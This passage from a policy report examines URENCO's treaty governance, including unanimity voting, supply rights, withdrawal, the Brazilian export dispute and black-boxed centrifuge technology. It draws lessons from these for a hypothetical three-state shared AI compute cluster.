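A sale needed the consent of all three governments, and each set conditions. Britain wanted to protect its security interests and get value for money. Germany wanted assurances on non-proliferation, the protection of the technology and the company's economic future. The Dutch wanted the three governments to have formal powers to override the new shareholders. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, these would have let the governments:

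- oversee compliance with the treaty, new enrichment contracts and the disposal of radioactive waste
- control the hiring of directors, and dismiss any who exposed the company to proliferation, safety or supply risks
- approve each shareholder and the size of its holding, and take away its voting rights
- veto later share sales and changes to the company's structure

Article II already gave the governments control over changes in the company's composition, so a veto over later sales would mostly have restated an existing power. The powers over directors, contracts and voting rights went considerably further, covering matters the treaty had left to the owners and the board. Representatives of the British and German shareholders, and some interested buyers, warned the Dutch that nobody would want to buy on these terms.

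Hibbs and Rengifo thought the sale was unlikely to increase proliferation risk, because the governments would still be responsible for protecting the technology. They suggested a new agreement among the three governments that would define their powers in more detail and leave routine business to the shareholders. In October 2013 the governments were still negotiating. The same four shareholders own the company today, though it is unclear how much the Dutch demands contributed to that.

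The dispute does show how much a single government could ask for in return for its consent. Britain owned its shares outright but could not sell them without Dutch approval, and the Dutch used this veto to seek new powers over the whole company. Investors in a shared cluster would pay less for a share, or refuse to buy one, if they thought a member government might later demand control over directors and contracts. It would be safer to write such powers into the founding agreement, so that investors could take them into account in the price.

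### Germany's reported plan to buy in

In November 2026 the German third of URENCO was for sale again, this time apparently to the German government. The Bundestag's final revision of the draft 2027 budget, on 12 November, added €4 billion for buying and holding shares in energy companies, without mentioning URENCO. The newspaper Welt reported, citing insiders, that the government intended the money for RWE's and E.ON's shares in URENCO. Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) carried the report in the Netherlands the same evening.

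The Süddeutsche Zeitung also reported the plan, and people in the Bundestag confirmed it to the German news agency dpa, whose report appeared in the investors' magazine BÖRSE ONLINE. There was no official confirmation that day. The economics ministry declined to discuss confidential talks, the finance ministry and the utilities declined to comment, and a URENCO spokesman said the company generally does not comment on its ownership. E.ON's shares rose 1.5 percent, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026).

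The Bundestag had passed the 2027 budget by 27 November, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *„Das Parlament“: Bundeshaushalt 2027 beschlossen* (2026). A budget item only makes money available; it does not mean that the utilities have agreed to sell or that the government has bought anything. The purchase is best described as a plan that several newspapers have reported and unnamed people in parliament have confirmed, not as a completed or officially announced deal. If €4 billion would buy the whole German third, the price values the company at about €12 billion.

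The reports give several reasons for the plan. The utilities no longer run nuclear power stations in Germany, so the stake has no strategic value for them, and insiders told Welt that the utilities were also uncomfortable with URENCO's growing military work for Britain. *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026) summarises a Handelsblatt report that cited government sources. The sources said there was American interest in buying into URENCO, that Britain asked Berlin to help keep the company under European control, and that the German government quickly agreed to take over the shares to prevent an American purchase.

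Germany could presumably have stopped an American buyer without purchasing the shares itself, by voting against the sale in the Joint Committee. But a veto would have left the shares with RWE and E.ON, which did not want them. It could not have made the two companies keen to invest in new centrifuges or to support a change in strategy that they disliked. An openly hostile vote would also have caused diplomatic friction, which a purchase by the German state might avoid. These are inferences, but they suggest why a government with a veto might still pay billions to become an owner.

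The purchase would fit the treaty fairly easily. Article I(3) allows a government to take part itself, so Germany could replace the companies it had nominated without an amendment. The Joint Committee would probably still have to approve the change, because it alters who takes part in the company. Germany would still have one vote on the committee. The main difference would be that all three governments would be both owners and supervisors, with no private owner left to press for profit when the governments had other aims.

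German politicians disagree about the federal government's plan to take a stake in Urenco. Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat who specialises in foreign affairs and defence, welcomed it (*Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes*, 2026). Mona Neubaur, the Green economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, told Wyputta (2026), in *Atomare Rüstung*, that the reports left her speechless. She objected to the cost and to supporting a shift from energy towards military uses. Neubaur also heads the state's nuclear oversight, which makes her responsible for regulating Urenco's German plant.

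### Disputes, new partners and amendments

Disputes about what the treaty means or how the members apply it go first to the Joint Committee, which tries to reach a friendly settlement. If it fails, the governments try to settle the matter themselves. If that fails too, any government involved can take the dispute to arbitration under Article VIII.

Each dispute goes to a new arbitration commission. If two governments are in dispute, each appoints one member. If all three are involved, the two on the same side appoint one member together. The two members choose a chairman. The governments have two months to appoint their members, and the chairman must be in place within three months of the request. If anyone misses a deadline, any government in the dispute can ask the President of the European Court of Human Rights to make the appointment, or another senior judge if the President comes from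 one of the countries involved. The commission decides by majority, and nobody can appeal.

However, any other member can prevent arbitration by objecting "on security grounds", and Article VIII does not require it to justify the objection. This is understandable, since arbitrators might have to examine secret centrifuge designs. But many of the most serious disputes about enrichment involve security, so a member could block arbitration in the cases where it might be needed most. Disputes over a frontier model would have the same problem, because the evidence could include the model's weights or details of its ability to attack computer systems.

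Arbitration would also do little to resolve an ordinary deadlock. A government that votes against an export when the treaty allows it to has not broken the treaty, even if the others think the decision foolish. The arbitrators can decide what the rules mean, but they have no general power to give consent on a government's behalf.

Bringing in new partners also requires the governments to agree. Under Article IX, the three governments can jointly make agreements with other states or international organisations after the Joint Committee has considered the proposal, but the treaty has no procedure for another state simply to join as a fourth member. When URENCO expanded abroad, the governments negotiated separate treaties. The Treaty of Washington, signed on 24 July 1992, applied the same conditions to a plant in the United States. The Treaty of Cardiff, signed on 12 July 2005, did the same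 for France's part in the centrifuge business and set up a separate committee for it. Neither treaty gave the new partner a seat on the original committee. The process could be slow. Hibbs and Rengifo write that the Dutch parliament needed two years to debate and ratify the Cardiff treaty.

Article XIII makes the founding rules harder still to change. The governments' representatives on the Joint Committee must approve an amendment unanimously, and then each government must accept it in writing. The amendment takes effect 30 days after the Dutch government receives the last acceptance.

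These rules would suit the founders of a small cluster who wanted to add customers without giving them votes. A fourth state could get computing time or access to a model under a separate agreement, while A, B and C continued to control the weights. The fourth state might not accept this if it were paying about as much as they were. Several AI proposals would start with a few countries and add more later, so the founders would need to decide early whether newcomers could ever become full members.

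### Protection and delay

Unanimity made it safer for the founders to join, because no member had to predict who its allies on the committee would be in twenty years. West Germany could not get a plant on its own territory without British and Dutch consent, and Britain and the Netherlands could not outvote West Germany and transfer shared technology to someone it distrusted.

The cost is that any member can hold up the others, and this gets worse as membership grows. Suppose that each government independently approves nine proposals out of ten. With n members, the share that passes is:

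0.9ⁿ

If each member independently approved 90 percent of proposals and all had to agree, three members would pass about 73 percent, five would pass 59 percent, and 18, the number of states that signed the EU's joint purchasing agreement for gigafactories, would pass 15 percent. If only two of the three had to agree, they would pass about 97 percent. In practice, governments bargain, amend proposals and avoid bringing forward ones that are sure to fail, rather than voting independently. A real committee would therefore reject fewer proposals than these figures imply, though the bargaining takes time.

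The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the committee does nothing. URENCO cannot export a centrifuge without unanimous approval, so one government can stop the export by voting no. But the governments can stop an activity that needs no approval only by issuing a unanimous directive, so one government can let the activity continue by refusing to join the other two.

Copying the words "by unanimous vote" from the Treaty of Almelo into an agreement on shared AI compute would not settle whether training continues when members disagree. Suppose members A and B come to believe that a model in training is dangerous, and C disagrees. If the operator can continue until it receives a unanimous order to stop, C can keep the training going. If the operator needs unanimous approval to continue, A alone can stop it.

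### Sorting the cluster's decisions

The table sorts the main decisions for A, B and C following URENCO's model. Its rows are inferred from the treaty, except the last, which has no counterpart in Article II.

| Decision | Who decides | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs, staffing and the daily queue of jobs | The operator | The operator carries on |
| Computing time within each state's third | The operator, under a fixed rule | The rule applies |
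| A large joint training run | All three approve a programme, and the operator starts runs within it | The run does not start |
| Security rules and access to the weights | All three | The existing rules remain |
| Sending weights or secret training methods abroad | All three | They stay inside the three states |
| A new site, a new partner or a sale of shares | All three | Nothing changes |
| An emergency stop | Any one state, for a limited time | The run stops until the time expires |

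Even scheduling is not entirely routine. If each state wants all 90,000 accelerators for four months to train its own model, the last state will start eight months after the first. If the partners replace their chips every two years, that delay is a third of each generation's useful life. The states could rotate the order each year, as URENCO's governments rotate the chair, and write this into the agreement so that the operator could apply it without asking them.

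Delay would do little harm in many of the other decisions. A year of negotiation over a new member or a sale of shares might annoy investors, but the cluster would keep running, as URENCO's centrifuges did during the slow talks of 2013. Slowing the release of weights might even be useful, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

Training runs are different because a 90-day wait for the three states' approval could leave the accelerators idle. That would waste about 194 million accelerator-hours, nearly a quarter of the year's capacity and as much computing as the 90-day training run in the earlier example. In practice the operator could use the machines for other work, but the model would still come out three months later, when a competitor might already have a better one. Article VIII allows roughly 90 days just to set up an arbitral commission.

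The natural solution is to approve a programme in advance. A, B and C could agree once a year on how much computing the operator may use for a training run, which tests the model must pass and who may use it afterwards. The operator would need another vote only to go outside those limits. URENCO works similarly, since the committee does not have to vote on each batch of fuel for a Dutch power station.

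Limits would be harder to set for AI than for enrichment. Gronau's permit can specify 5 percent uranium-235, but the states would have no equivalent number for a dangerous model, and a model may acquire abilities during training that nobody planned for. The operator would probably have to consult the governments more often than URENCO does, and on questions where their experts disagreed. Consensus has been workable for URENCO partly because its product changes slowly and the committee can leave most decisions to the company. A frontier AI project would have less of both advantages.

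Even a well-run committee might be too slow in an emergency. One option is to let any state stop a run for 14 days and require a second state's consent to extend the stop. A single pause of the whole cluster would lose at most about 30 million accelerator-hours, or 3.8 percent of the year's capacity. If each state could use this power once a year, the total loss could reach about 11.5 percent. That is a substantial loss, and a state might threaten a pause to win an argument about something else. But unlike an unlimited veto over continuing the run, this power would limit what one member can do by itself.

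The state that hosts a site could also cut off the electricity, whatever the agreement's terms. With 30,000 accelerators in each country, A could physically stop only a third of the cluster, but that might be enough to halt a training run that needed all three sites. An equal vote would give B and C a right to object, but they would still depend on A to turn the machines back on.

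## The members' right to be supplied and what they gave up for it

A seat on the Joint Committee let a government block decisions but did not guarantee fuel for that government's power stations. Article III of the Treaty of Almelo separately gives customers in the three countries a claim to supply from the joint company. In return, the governments agreed not to use centrifuges commercially except through the partnership.

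### Best endeavours, then an obligation

The *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1971) requires the company to use its "best endeavours" to meet any order for enrichment from a customer in Britain, the Netherlands or Germany, even if it would have to build new capacity. The company meets this duty if it does everything it reasonably can, whether or not it fills the order.

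If an order requires new capacity, the company and the other two governments may put up some of the money. The company must fill the order if the customer's government, or businesses in its country, agree to pay the rest. The other two governments never have to contribute, but they cannot keep a partner short of fuel merely by refusing to invest.

Events in the United States soon showed why a buyer might want such a promise. *URENCO's Role In The Nuclear Fuel Chain*, by Bannink, Diehl and Mariotte, reports that the American government stopped accepting new enrichment orders in 1974 because it had already sold more than its plants could produce, and that it accepted none for four years. URENCO could not have refused orders in this way from a member that was prepared to pay for another plant.

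However, Article III sets no price or delivery date, and no rule for whose order comes first when two members want the same capacity. It also doesn't entitle a government that owns a third of the company to a third of the output. New capacity takes years to build. The 2023 Almelo extension is due to start operating in 2027, according to World Nuclear News, and a second, announced in October 2025, is due to start by 2030. A member that waited until it was short of fuel to use its right would therefore stay short for some time.

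URENCO has to serve customers in the member countries, but those customers can buy elsewhere. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Netherlands was getting the little enrichment it needed under a long-term American contract in about 1980, even though it owned a third of URENCO and had one of its plants.

The supply arrangement seems to have worked under ordinary conditions. By February 1980 URENCO had delivered fuel to electricity companies in all three countries, according to a British minister (Hansard (1980)), and its output in 1979 was about 390 tonnes of SWU. It is harder to find out whether any government has ever had to use the stronger form of the right, because the Joint Committee's papers are secret. Bannink reports that the Laka Foundation asked for some of them and lost in an Amsterdam court, which held that the treaty's secrecy rules take precedence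 over Dutch law.

### The ban on going it alone

In exchange, no government may "engage in, or promote or assist in any way" the commercial use of gas centrifuges for enrichment outside the partnership. For example, West Germany could not subsidise a rival centrifuge company, even if it thought URENCO was badly run. Separate rules limit rival research.

The ban covers only one process, the centrifuge, so Britain could keep running its old diffusion plant at Capenhurst, and West Germany could develop the jet nozzle, which separates the two forms of uranium by forcing gas around a tight curve. It also covers only commercial use, so it does not settle whether Britain may enrich uranium for its military reactors. Each government gave up the chance to use the centrifuge, its most promising technology, to compete with its partners.

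A supply guarantee does not have to come with such a ban. Russia and Kazakhstan agreed in 2007 to set up an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, which offers its members assured access to enrichment. Members can still develop their own enrichment programmes, as Anton Khlopkov explains in a volume edited by Yudin (2011), *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Russia could allow this because it was not sharing its technology with them. URENCO's founders were pooling theirs, and each had to worry that a partner would learn from the others and then leave to compete with them.

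A literal copy of the ban would bar A, B and C, the three states in the hypothetical cluster, from using accelerators commercially outside it. No government could accept this, since its banks, hospitals and software companies rely on data centres. The ban would instead have to cover what the partnership produces, such as the jointly trained model and the methods used to train it. This is an inference from the purpose of Article III. The narrower ban would leave each state free to support its own AI companies, so a state might put its best researchers into a national company and treat the cluster as a cheap source of computing.

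### Leaving

Under Article XV, a government can give notice of withdrawal once the treaty has been in force for ten years, and it leaves a year after giving notice. The founders therefore could not give notice before July 1981 or leave before July 1982. When a government gives notice, the partners must promptly negotiate the consequences. Under Article XVI, all three governments can also agree to end the treaty at any time, with a protocol that divides the assets and debts.

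The treaty leaves the terms of a member's departure to negotiation. It does not specify what the departing member's shares are worth, whether the member keeps a plant on its territory, or whether its power stations can still order fuel. It also has no procedure for expelling a member. A government that wanted to remove a partner would have to persuade it to go, or leave and start again with the other partner.

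Under Article XVII, a member that leaves is still bound by its most sensitive duties, which are the rules on secrecy, inspection, and keeping the technology from states seeking nuclear weapons, until the governments agree on replacements. The ban on independent centrifuge businesses is not among these duties, so a state that left could probably enter the market on its own, unless the exit negotiations prevented it. It would still have to protect the shared secrets.

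Bannink writes that, according to the prevailing view, the treaty would have ended if one member left, and that members came to use the threat of leaving to force decisions. The partners evidently took the risk seriously. In February 1979, more than two years before any member could give notice, Tony Benn told Parliament that the governments were discussing extending their collaboration until at least 1991 (Hansard). The treaty had no expiry date, so they were presumably discussing a promise not to leave.

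Ten years would be a long commitment for an AI cluster. If the members bought new chips every one or two years, as Belfield expects, they would be committing to five to ten generations of hardware. It might be more practical to let a member leave at the end of a generation, after it had paid for the machines it helped order. The duties that still bound a member after it left would matter more than in enrichment, because a member that had received the model's weights would take them with it.

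### The Brazilian contract

The supply arrangements were most strained when West Germany promised URENCO's fuel to a customer outside the three countries. In 1975 it agreed to help Brazil build eight nuclear power stations and to transfer the technology for making their fuel. Brazil would have preferred centrifuges, but the British and Dutch vetoed this, according to Bandarra's *From Bonn with love* (2021), a history based on German and Brazilian archives. West Germany instead offered the jet nozzle process, which it could do without their consent. The process was not yet ready for commercial use, so URENCO was to enrich the first fuel.

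Article III protects customers in the member countries, so it did not cover West Germany's promise to supply fuel to Brazil. Exporting the fuel required the Joint Committee's approval, which either of West Germany's partners could block.

The Dutch objected because Brazil could extract plutonium from the spent fuel by reprocessing it, and the German deal included the technology for this. In 1974 India had tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civil purposes. Brazil had accepted IAEA inspection for the German deal but had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Dutch government at first refused to allow the export unless Brazil signed. Later the argument narrowed to who would control any plutonium. The IAEA's statute allowed for international storage, but no such system existed yet, and Brazil did not want foreigners exercising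 special powers on its territory.

Britain was more accommodating about fuel than it had been about centrifuges. In March 1978 an MP asked Benn whether he would veto the export, and Benn replied that the safeguards were adequate and there was "no need for a veto" (Hansard (1978)).

By then the Dutch government had largely given way. In December 1977 it accepted a compromise that let Brazil store the plutonium under IAEA rules if these existed by 1985, when reprocessing might begin. Otherwise, the four governments would make their own arrangements. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978), a secret bulletin for senior American officials, reported that the Dutch had little leverage because their partners were willing to supply Brazil regardless of what the Dutch decided. West Germany was also in a hurry. Bandarra quotes Chancellor Helmut Schmidt warning that Brazil might turn to the United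 States or France after its commitment ran out on 31 March 1978.

The Dutch parliament was less willing to compromise. Around the beginning of February 1978 it approved the expansion of the Almelo plant, but demanded firmer arrangements for the plutonium by 1981, when deliveries were due to start. Later that year it narrowly approved the supply. The parties in favour had 81 of the 150 seats, according to the chronology Kernenergie in Nederland, and critics within the Christian Democratic party voted with them only under the threat of a cabinet crisis.

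The Tractatenblad's *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978) contains the notes that Brazil and the Netherlands exchanged on 1 September 1978. Under the notes, all the uranium and any plutonium made from it would remain under the 1976 inspection agreement, which forbade their use in explosives. Brazil needed West German consent to export any of this material. The four governments would promote an IAEA storage system and, if none was ready in time for reprocessing in Brazil, would agree on one of their own. The Dutch ambassador added that they should start work on a substitute if no IAEA system existed two years before reprocessing was due. Three days later, in another exchange printed in the Tractatenblad, West Germany promised to get Dutch agreement before consenting to the re-export of material from Almelo.

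In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an essay first published in 1981, Scheinman (2004) treats the affair as a success for multinational control, because Dutch pressure made West Germany renegotiate a weak contract without disrupting the company's ordinary work. That seems a little generous. The Dutch did win the promise about plutonium and a say over re-exports, neither of which they would have had over a purely German plant. But the storage terms of September were close to those of December, which parliament had found inadequate, and the storage system they relied on still did not exist. The delay also caused no fuel shortage, since deliveries were not yet due, as Benn pointed out in June 1978 (Hansard (1978)).

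Sales to outsiders have continued to need the governments' approval. When URENCO wanted to supply two Taiwanese power stations from late 2000, it had to ask all three governments. They agreed in principle, provided the usual non-proliferation guarantees were in place. The Dutch government had promised in 1983 to consult its parliament about any such sale.

The operator of a shared AI cluster would find it harder to tell who was an outsider. Enriched uranium has to cross a border to reach a foreign reactor, and officials can stop it there. A company registered in A could order computing time as a domestic customer and resell it over the internet to users in a fourth state, D, without moving any accelerators. If A, B and C wanted the control over exports that the Dutch used, they would have to make their supply guarantee depend on who finally used the computing, and the operator would have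 to check who that was.

### Why Gronau mattered

The Brazilian dispute also showed West Germany how much it depended on Dutch politics. West Germany's share of URENCO's capacity was at Almelo, so a Dutch refusal to enlarge the plant would have delayed German enrichment too. A refusal was a real possibility, since the Dutch Labour Party's congress voted by 6,511 to 5,114 against expanding Almelo, and the congress of the Radicals, a smaller party of the left, wanted the Netherlands to leave URENCO at the first opportunity.

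Britain and West Germany pressed the Dutch hard to go ahead with the expansion. According to a CIA bulletin, they could have claimed enormous damages if parliament had refused. It is unclear which article would have supported such a claim, though the company's duty to build capacity for members' orders is an obvious candidate. According to the bulletin, some West German businessmen were disappointed when parliament said yes, because they had hoped for an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau.

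West Germany got its plant anyway. Benn announced the agreement on Gronau five months after the settlement with Brazil, along with the expansion of Almelo to 600 tonnes of SWU a year and Capenhurst to 400. The timing suggests that the dispute strengthened the case for Gronau, but does not prove that it led to the agreement. West Germany was URENCO's largest potential customer, with expected demand of 2,250 tonnes a year by 1990, and it had good economic reasons to want its own plant.

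Once West Germany had its own plant at Gronau, which began production in August 1985, the Dutch parliament could no longer hold up German capacity by refusing to expand a Dutch plant. Gronau also improved West Germany's position if the partnership broke up. SIPRI observed that, with a plant there and the right to leave on a year's notice, the country would be very close to an independent enrichment capability. West German exports remained subject to the Dutch veto, which applied wherever URENCO enriched the uranium.

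Plant financing moved in the same direction. The partners had intended to split the cost of each plant equally, wherever it was. By the mid-1970s the host country was paying two-thirds, and by about 1981 it was paying 90 percent, according to Scheinman. A government that wanted more capacity was increasingly paying for it on its own territory, where it could also most easily keep control of it.

### Owning a share of Eurodif

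By contrast, Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company founded in 1973, gave each member a share of its output in proportion to the member's investment. Its only plant was at Tricastin in France, and France ran the plant and kept the diffusion technology to itself. The other members needed only money and a use for the fuel, and did not have to develop anything or persuade their own voters to accept an enrichment plant.

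Italy had taken about 23 percent of Eurodif, which came to nearly 2,500 tonnes of SWU a year at the plant's full capacity of 10,800 tonnes. It soon cut back its nuclear programme until it needed only a few hundred tonnes a year, but it still had to take its share and pay for it. One way to use up the surplus was to buy 20,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the United States and enrich it back to the level of natural uranium, even though buying natural uranium might have been cheaper. In 1980 France agreed to take over part of Italy's stake, which gave France majority control of Eurodif.

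Iran had the opposite problem, because it owned 10 percent of Eurodif but never received any enriched uranium from the plant. It bought the share from Sweden in 1975 and held it through Sofidif, a joint company with France. Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, which owned a quarter of Eurodif. Ten percent of full production would have been 1,080 tonnes of SWU a year, enough for eight or nine large reactors.

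The Iranian revolution of 1979 is a large part of why Iran received no fuel. Tricastin started production that year, just as work on Iran's reactors stopped. Iran cancelled two reactors it had ordered from France, and the German builder of another abandoned it when it was about 80 percent complete. In 1980 the new government reportedly told its European suppliers that it did not recognise the old government's reactor contracts. The foreign minister announced that Iran wanted to sell its shares, but the head of its atomic energy commission contradicted him shortly afterwards. Iran also had a financial dispute with Eurodif. At this point Iran had no working power reactor that could have used the fuel, so its failure to receive any is not simply a case of a host cutting off a partner.

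Iran's shares would not have enabled it to get its tenth of the uranium out of Tricastin, because France ran the plant, held the technology and controlled the border. Iran could only make a legal claim or perhaps sell its stake.

Brazil owned none of URENCO and had only a contract, but West Germany argued Brazil's case inside the partnership, and Brazil could threaten to buy elsewhere. For a customer with other suppliers, this combination may be better protection than a minority shareholding. It would be worth much less in a shortage, as buyers without American contracts discovered in 1974.

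The Netherlands had the strongest position of these countries. It owned a third of URENCO, had a vote, and hosted a plant that nobody could enlarge without its consent. None of the others could have physically blocked a delivery to a Dutch reactor. A host country still needs uranium from abroad and spare parts for its centrifuges, but it can keep its plant running for a while without its partners' cooperation.

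### A asks for 45,000 accelerators

A, B and C each host 30,000 accelerators and are entitled to a third of the cluster's capacity. The Treaty of Almelo gives URENCO's members no such fixed share of output. Suppose that A, B and C add a supply clause copied from Article III, and that A asks for the equivalent of 45,000 accelerators.

The operator must first look for spare capacity. If B is using only 25,000 of its 30,000 and agrees to release the rest, A gets 5,000 more but is still 10,000 short. C is using its full share and does not have to give any of it up, because Article III does not rank any member's order above another's.

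The operator then has to try to buy 10,000 more accelerators. The EU's planned gigafactories are priced at €30 billion for about 600,000 accelerators, or around €50,000 each including buildings and surrounding equipment, so the expansion would cost about €500 million. Suppose the operator can borrow €200 million, C offers €50 million because it expects to need more capacity later, and B offers nothing. If A, or companies in A, provide the remaining €250 million, the operator must go ahead. If C had also offered nothing, A could still have obliged the operator to expand by providing €300 million.

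The states should decide in advance what that money buys, since Article III leaves this open. If A's contribution gave it more shares and votes, the richest member could gradually take over the cluster by asking for more computing. The members could keep their equal thirds if the contribution bought only the use of the new machines. URENCO's experience supports this second approach, since host governments paid for most of their own plants while each government kept one vote.

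A should also check whether it needs more machines. If it wants 45,000 accelerators for a single year's project, its existing 30,000 could do the same work in 18 months. The gigafactories will take about two years from the call for bids to operation. For one training run, using the existing machines for longer would therefore be quicker than building new ones, though the model would come out six months later than A wanted. The right to expansion is more useful to a state whose needs have grown permanently, for instance because many more of its citizens are using the model.

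### If B refuses

B could not stop the expansion by refusing to pay, but it could refuse to approve the site. Under URENCO's rules, a major installation needs unanimous consent, even if the company has a duty to supply the member that wants it. The treaty does not specify which rule prevails. A could argue that B was obstructing the duty to supply it, but arbitration might take longer than the useful life of the chips. The cluster's founders could avoid this by agreeing from the start that any member may add a certain number of accelerators at an existing site, at its own expense, without another vote.

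Suppose they do, and the operator installs the 10,000 new machines in A. Later, B quarrels with the others and shuts them out of its site. A loses the 10,000 accelerators it had there from its original share and the 5,000 it was borrowing. C loses 10,000. B keeps everything on its own territory and, for the moment, its share of the machines in A and C.

A and C can respond by shutting B out of theirs. If they divide B's former capacity at their sites equally, the numbers are as follows:

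| Situation | A can use | B can use | C can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| After the loan and the expansion | 45,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| B shuts out A and C | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| A and C shut out B | 40,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

After a complete break, each state has at least the 30,000 accelerators it started with, and A also has the 10,000 it added at home. By refusing, B has gained only the return of the 5,000 it had lent. The three states can no longer train a model on the whole cluster, which would hurt most if that was why they had joined.

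The result depends on every member having a site. If the original 90,000 accelerators had been split evenly between A and B, C would have owned a third of the cluster and had an equal vote, but a break would have left it with no machines. West Germany was in roughly this position until Gronau opened. C could ask for compensation in the founding agreement, preferably a fixed sum that an arbitrator could award quickly, but money would not immediately replace the computing if accelerators were scarce. C would be safer insisting on its own site before paying its share, even if three sites cost more to run than two.

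## Sharing output without sharing know-how

URENCO's founders, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, pooled their centrifuge know-how from 1971. This is easy to miss because later descriptions of the company call its plants black boxes. A black box is an arrangement in which someone runs or benefits from a machine without learning how its makers designed or built it. Power companies had this arrangement from the start, since they bought fuel and didn't need to see a centrifuge. The United States and France accepted it later, when they wanted URENCO's machines on their own territory. In the 2000s, the arrangement spread to URENCO's own plants in Europe.

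A, B and C, the three states in the hypothetical cluster, could follow either stage of URENCO's history. They could share everything about the models they train with each other and withhold it only from outsiders, as the founders did in 1971. Or they could leave that knowledge with a separate developer and become its customers, which is closer to how URENCO works now.

### The treaties of Washington, Cardiff and Paris

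URENCO could not build a plant in the United States without sending secret information there, so the governments first had to agree on how the Americans would protect it. They signed an interim agreement for the planning stage in April 1990 and the Treaty of Washington for the plant itself in July 1992. The treaty, published in Germany's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1994), allowed the transfer of centrifuge technology to a joint venture between URENCO and American companies, for peaceful, non-explosive use only. The plant opened at Eunice in 2010. *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, by the former American nuclear negotiator McGoldrick (2011), describes it as black-boxed.

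France wanted URENCO's centrifuges because they would use far less electricity than its diffusion plant at Tricastin. Developing its own would have been slow. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, estimates that a country needs 15 to 20 years to develop the technology, and that outside help shortens this by only a few years.

URENCO put its centrifuge development into a subsidiary, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), in 2003. The French company Areva, now Orano, took a half share in ETC in 2006, after Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France agreed the terms in the Treaty of Cardiff. URENCO transferred more than thirty years of know-how to ETC, and both owners received licences to use it.

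Under the treaty printed in the UK Government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), owning shares in ETC gives nobody access to classified information, even though someone who owns half of a company can normally expect access to its know-how. URENCO and Areva are instead each entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and ETC may not favour one customer or plant in the four countries over another.

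The two companies still compete to sell enrichment. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the European Commission barred them from giving ETC's managers any commercial data, for antitrust reasons. ETC's managers therefore know how the machines work but are not supposed to know the owners' business plans.

France also agreed, like the other three governments, not to support commercial centrifuge research outside ETC unless it has first offered the project to ETC and ETC has declined it. The treaty runs until 2036 and then renews for ten years at a time unless a government gives notice.

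A Quadripartite Committee of the four governments supervises ETC under the same voting rules as URENCO's Joint Committee, including unanimity. ETC needs the Quadripartite Committee's approval to send centrifuge technology outside the four countries, license its use there, change who controls the company or choose a manufacturing site. France therefore has a veto over sending the technology to other countries, although it has no seat on the Joint Committee. A security working group reports to the Quadripartite Committee and regularly discusses the protection of information with ETC's managers.

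The limits on what France may learn about the design are less clear. Glaser writes that only the URENCO countries have access to the technology, and McGoldrick writes that the treaty excludes Areva from classified design information. But the treaty's security annex lets citizens of any of the four countries see classified information if they have the right clearance and need it for their work, so a French engineer employed by ETC could presumably qualify. It is more certain that Areva cannot demand the designs as an owner.

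The Treaty of Paris, signed in February 2011, extended the arrangement to new American plants, because Areva wanted to build one in Idaho. The Eunice plant stayed under the Treaty of Washington. By October 2013 Areva had not built its Idaho plant, so the new treaty's rules had not been tested in practice.

### What an operator can see

ETC designs and makes the centrifuges and assembles them at the plant. Their most sensitive parts, including the rotor, the bearings and the scoops that draw off the gas, are sealed inside a casing. *Stemming the Spread of Enrichment Technology*, a Princeton student report (Habib, Jain and colleagues, 2006), explains that these parts can stay sealed because centrifuges need little or no maintenance. If the machines needed regular repairs, the operator would either have to learn how they worked or keep ETC's engineers permanently on site.

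The casings around ETC's centrifuges don't stop an operator from learning a good deal by running the plant. Glaser lists the speed of the rotors, the amount of uranium in each machine and how much separative work it does, all of which the manufacturers consider proprietary. The operator can calculate the separative work from the plant's output. If 1,000 centrifuges produce 7,000 kilograms of 4 percent fuel in a year, at 5.8 SWU per kilogram, they have done about 40,600 SWU of work, or about 41 each. The operator also sees how the cascades connect and gradually becomes skilled at running them.

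Hibbs and Rengifo also describe some "gray" areas. ETC has given regulators a limited amount of classified information, because they cannot judge whether a plant is safe without knowing something about its machines. It has also given some to the people who build the centrifuges. In the United States, a small number of people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and at URENCO's American subsidiary have received classified design data under formal agreements on how to handle it. ETC divides the information so that each person gets only part of it.

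The table compares what the different parties learn. The AI counterparts are inferences.

| Party in enrichment | What it learns about the centrifuge | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ETC, which designs and makes the machines | The full design | The developer that trains the model |
| Plant operator | Performance, and how the cascades work | The data centre that runs the model |
| Nuclear regulator | Selected design data | Independent experts who test the model |
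| Owner of ETC | Nothing classified merely by owning shares | A state that helps pay for the model |
| Power company | Almost nothing | A user who sends the model questions |

Sending information back to the designer can also cause problems. Data from an American enrichment plant may be Restricted Data, a legal category of nuclear secrets. Without a special rule, ETC might have been unable to learn how its own machines were performing in Idaho. The Treaty of Paris, printed in the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), allows the data to be released only if they contain nothing new to the Europeans.

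The European side first writes a guide to the classified data it expects the plant to produce. The guide gives the normal and extreme ranges of performance and the known kinds of malfunction, with supporting records from other plants. Once the American government has accepted the guide, a classifier at the plant, who must be an American citizen, checks data against it before they go abroad. For example, if the guide allowed for 1 to 10 failed machines a year in some part of the plant, the classifier could release a figure of 6 but would hold back 30.

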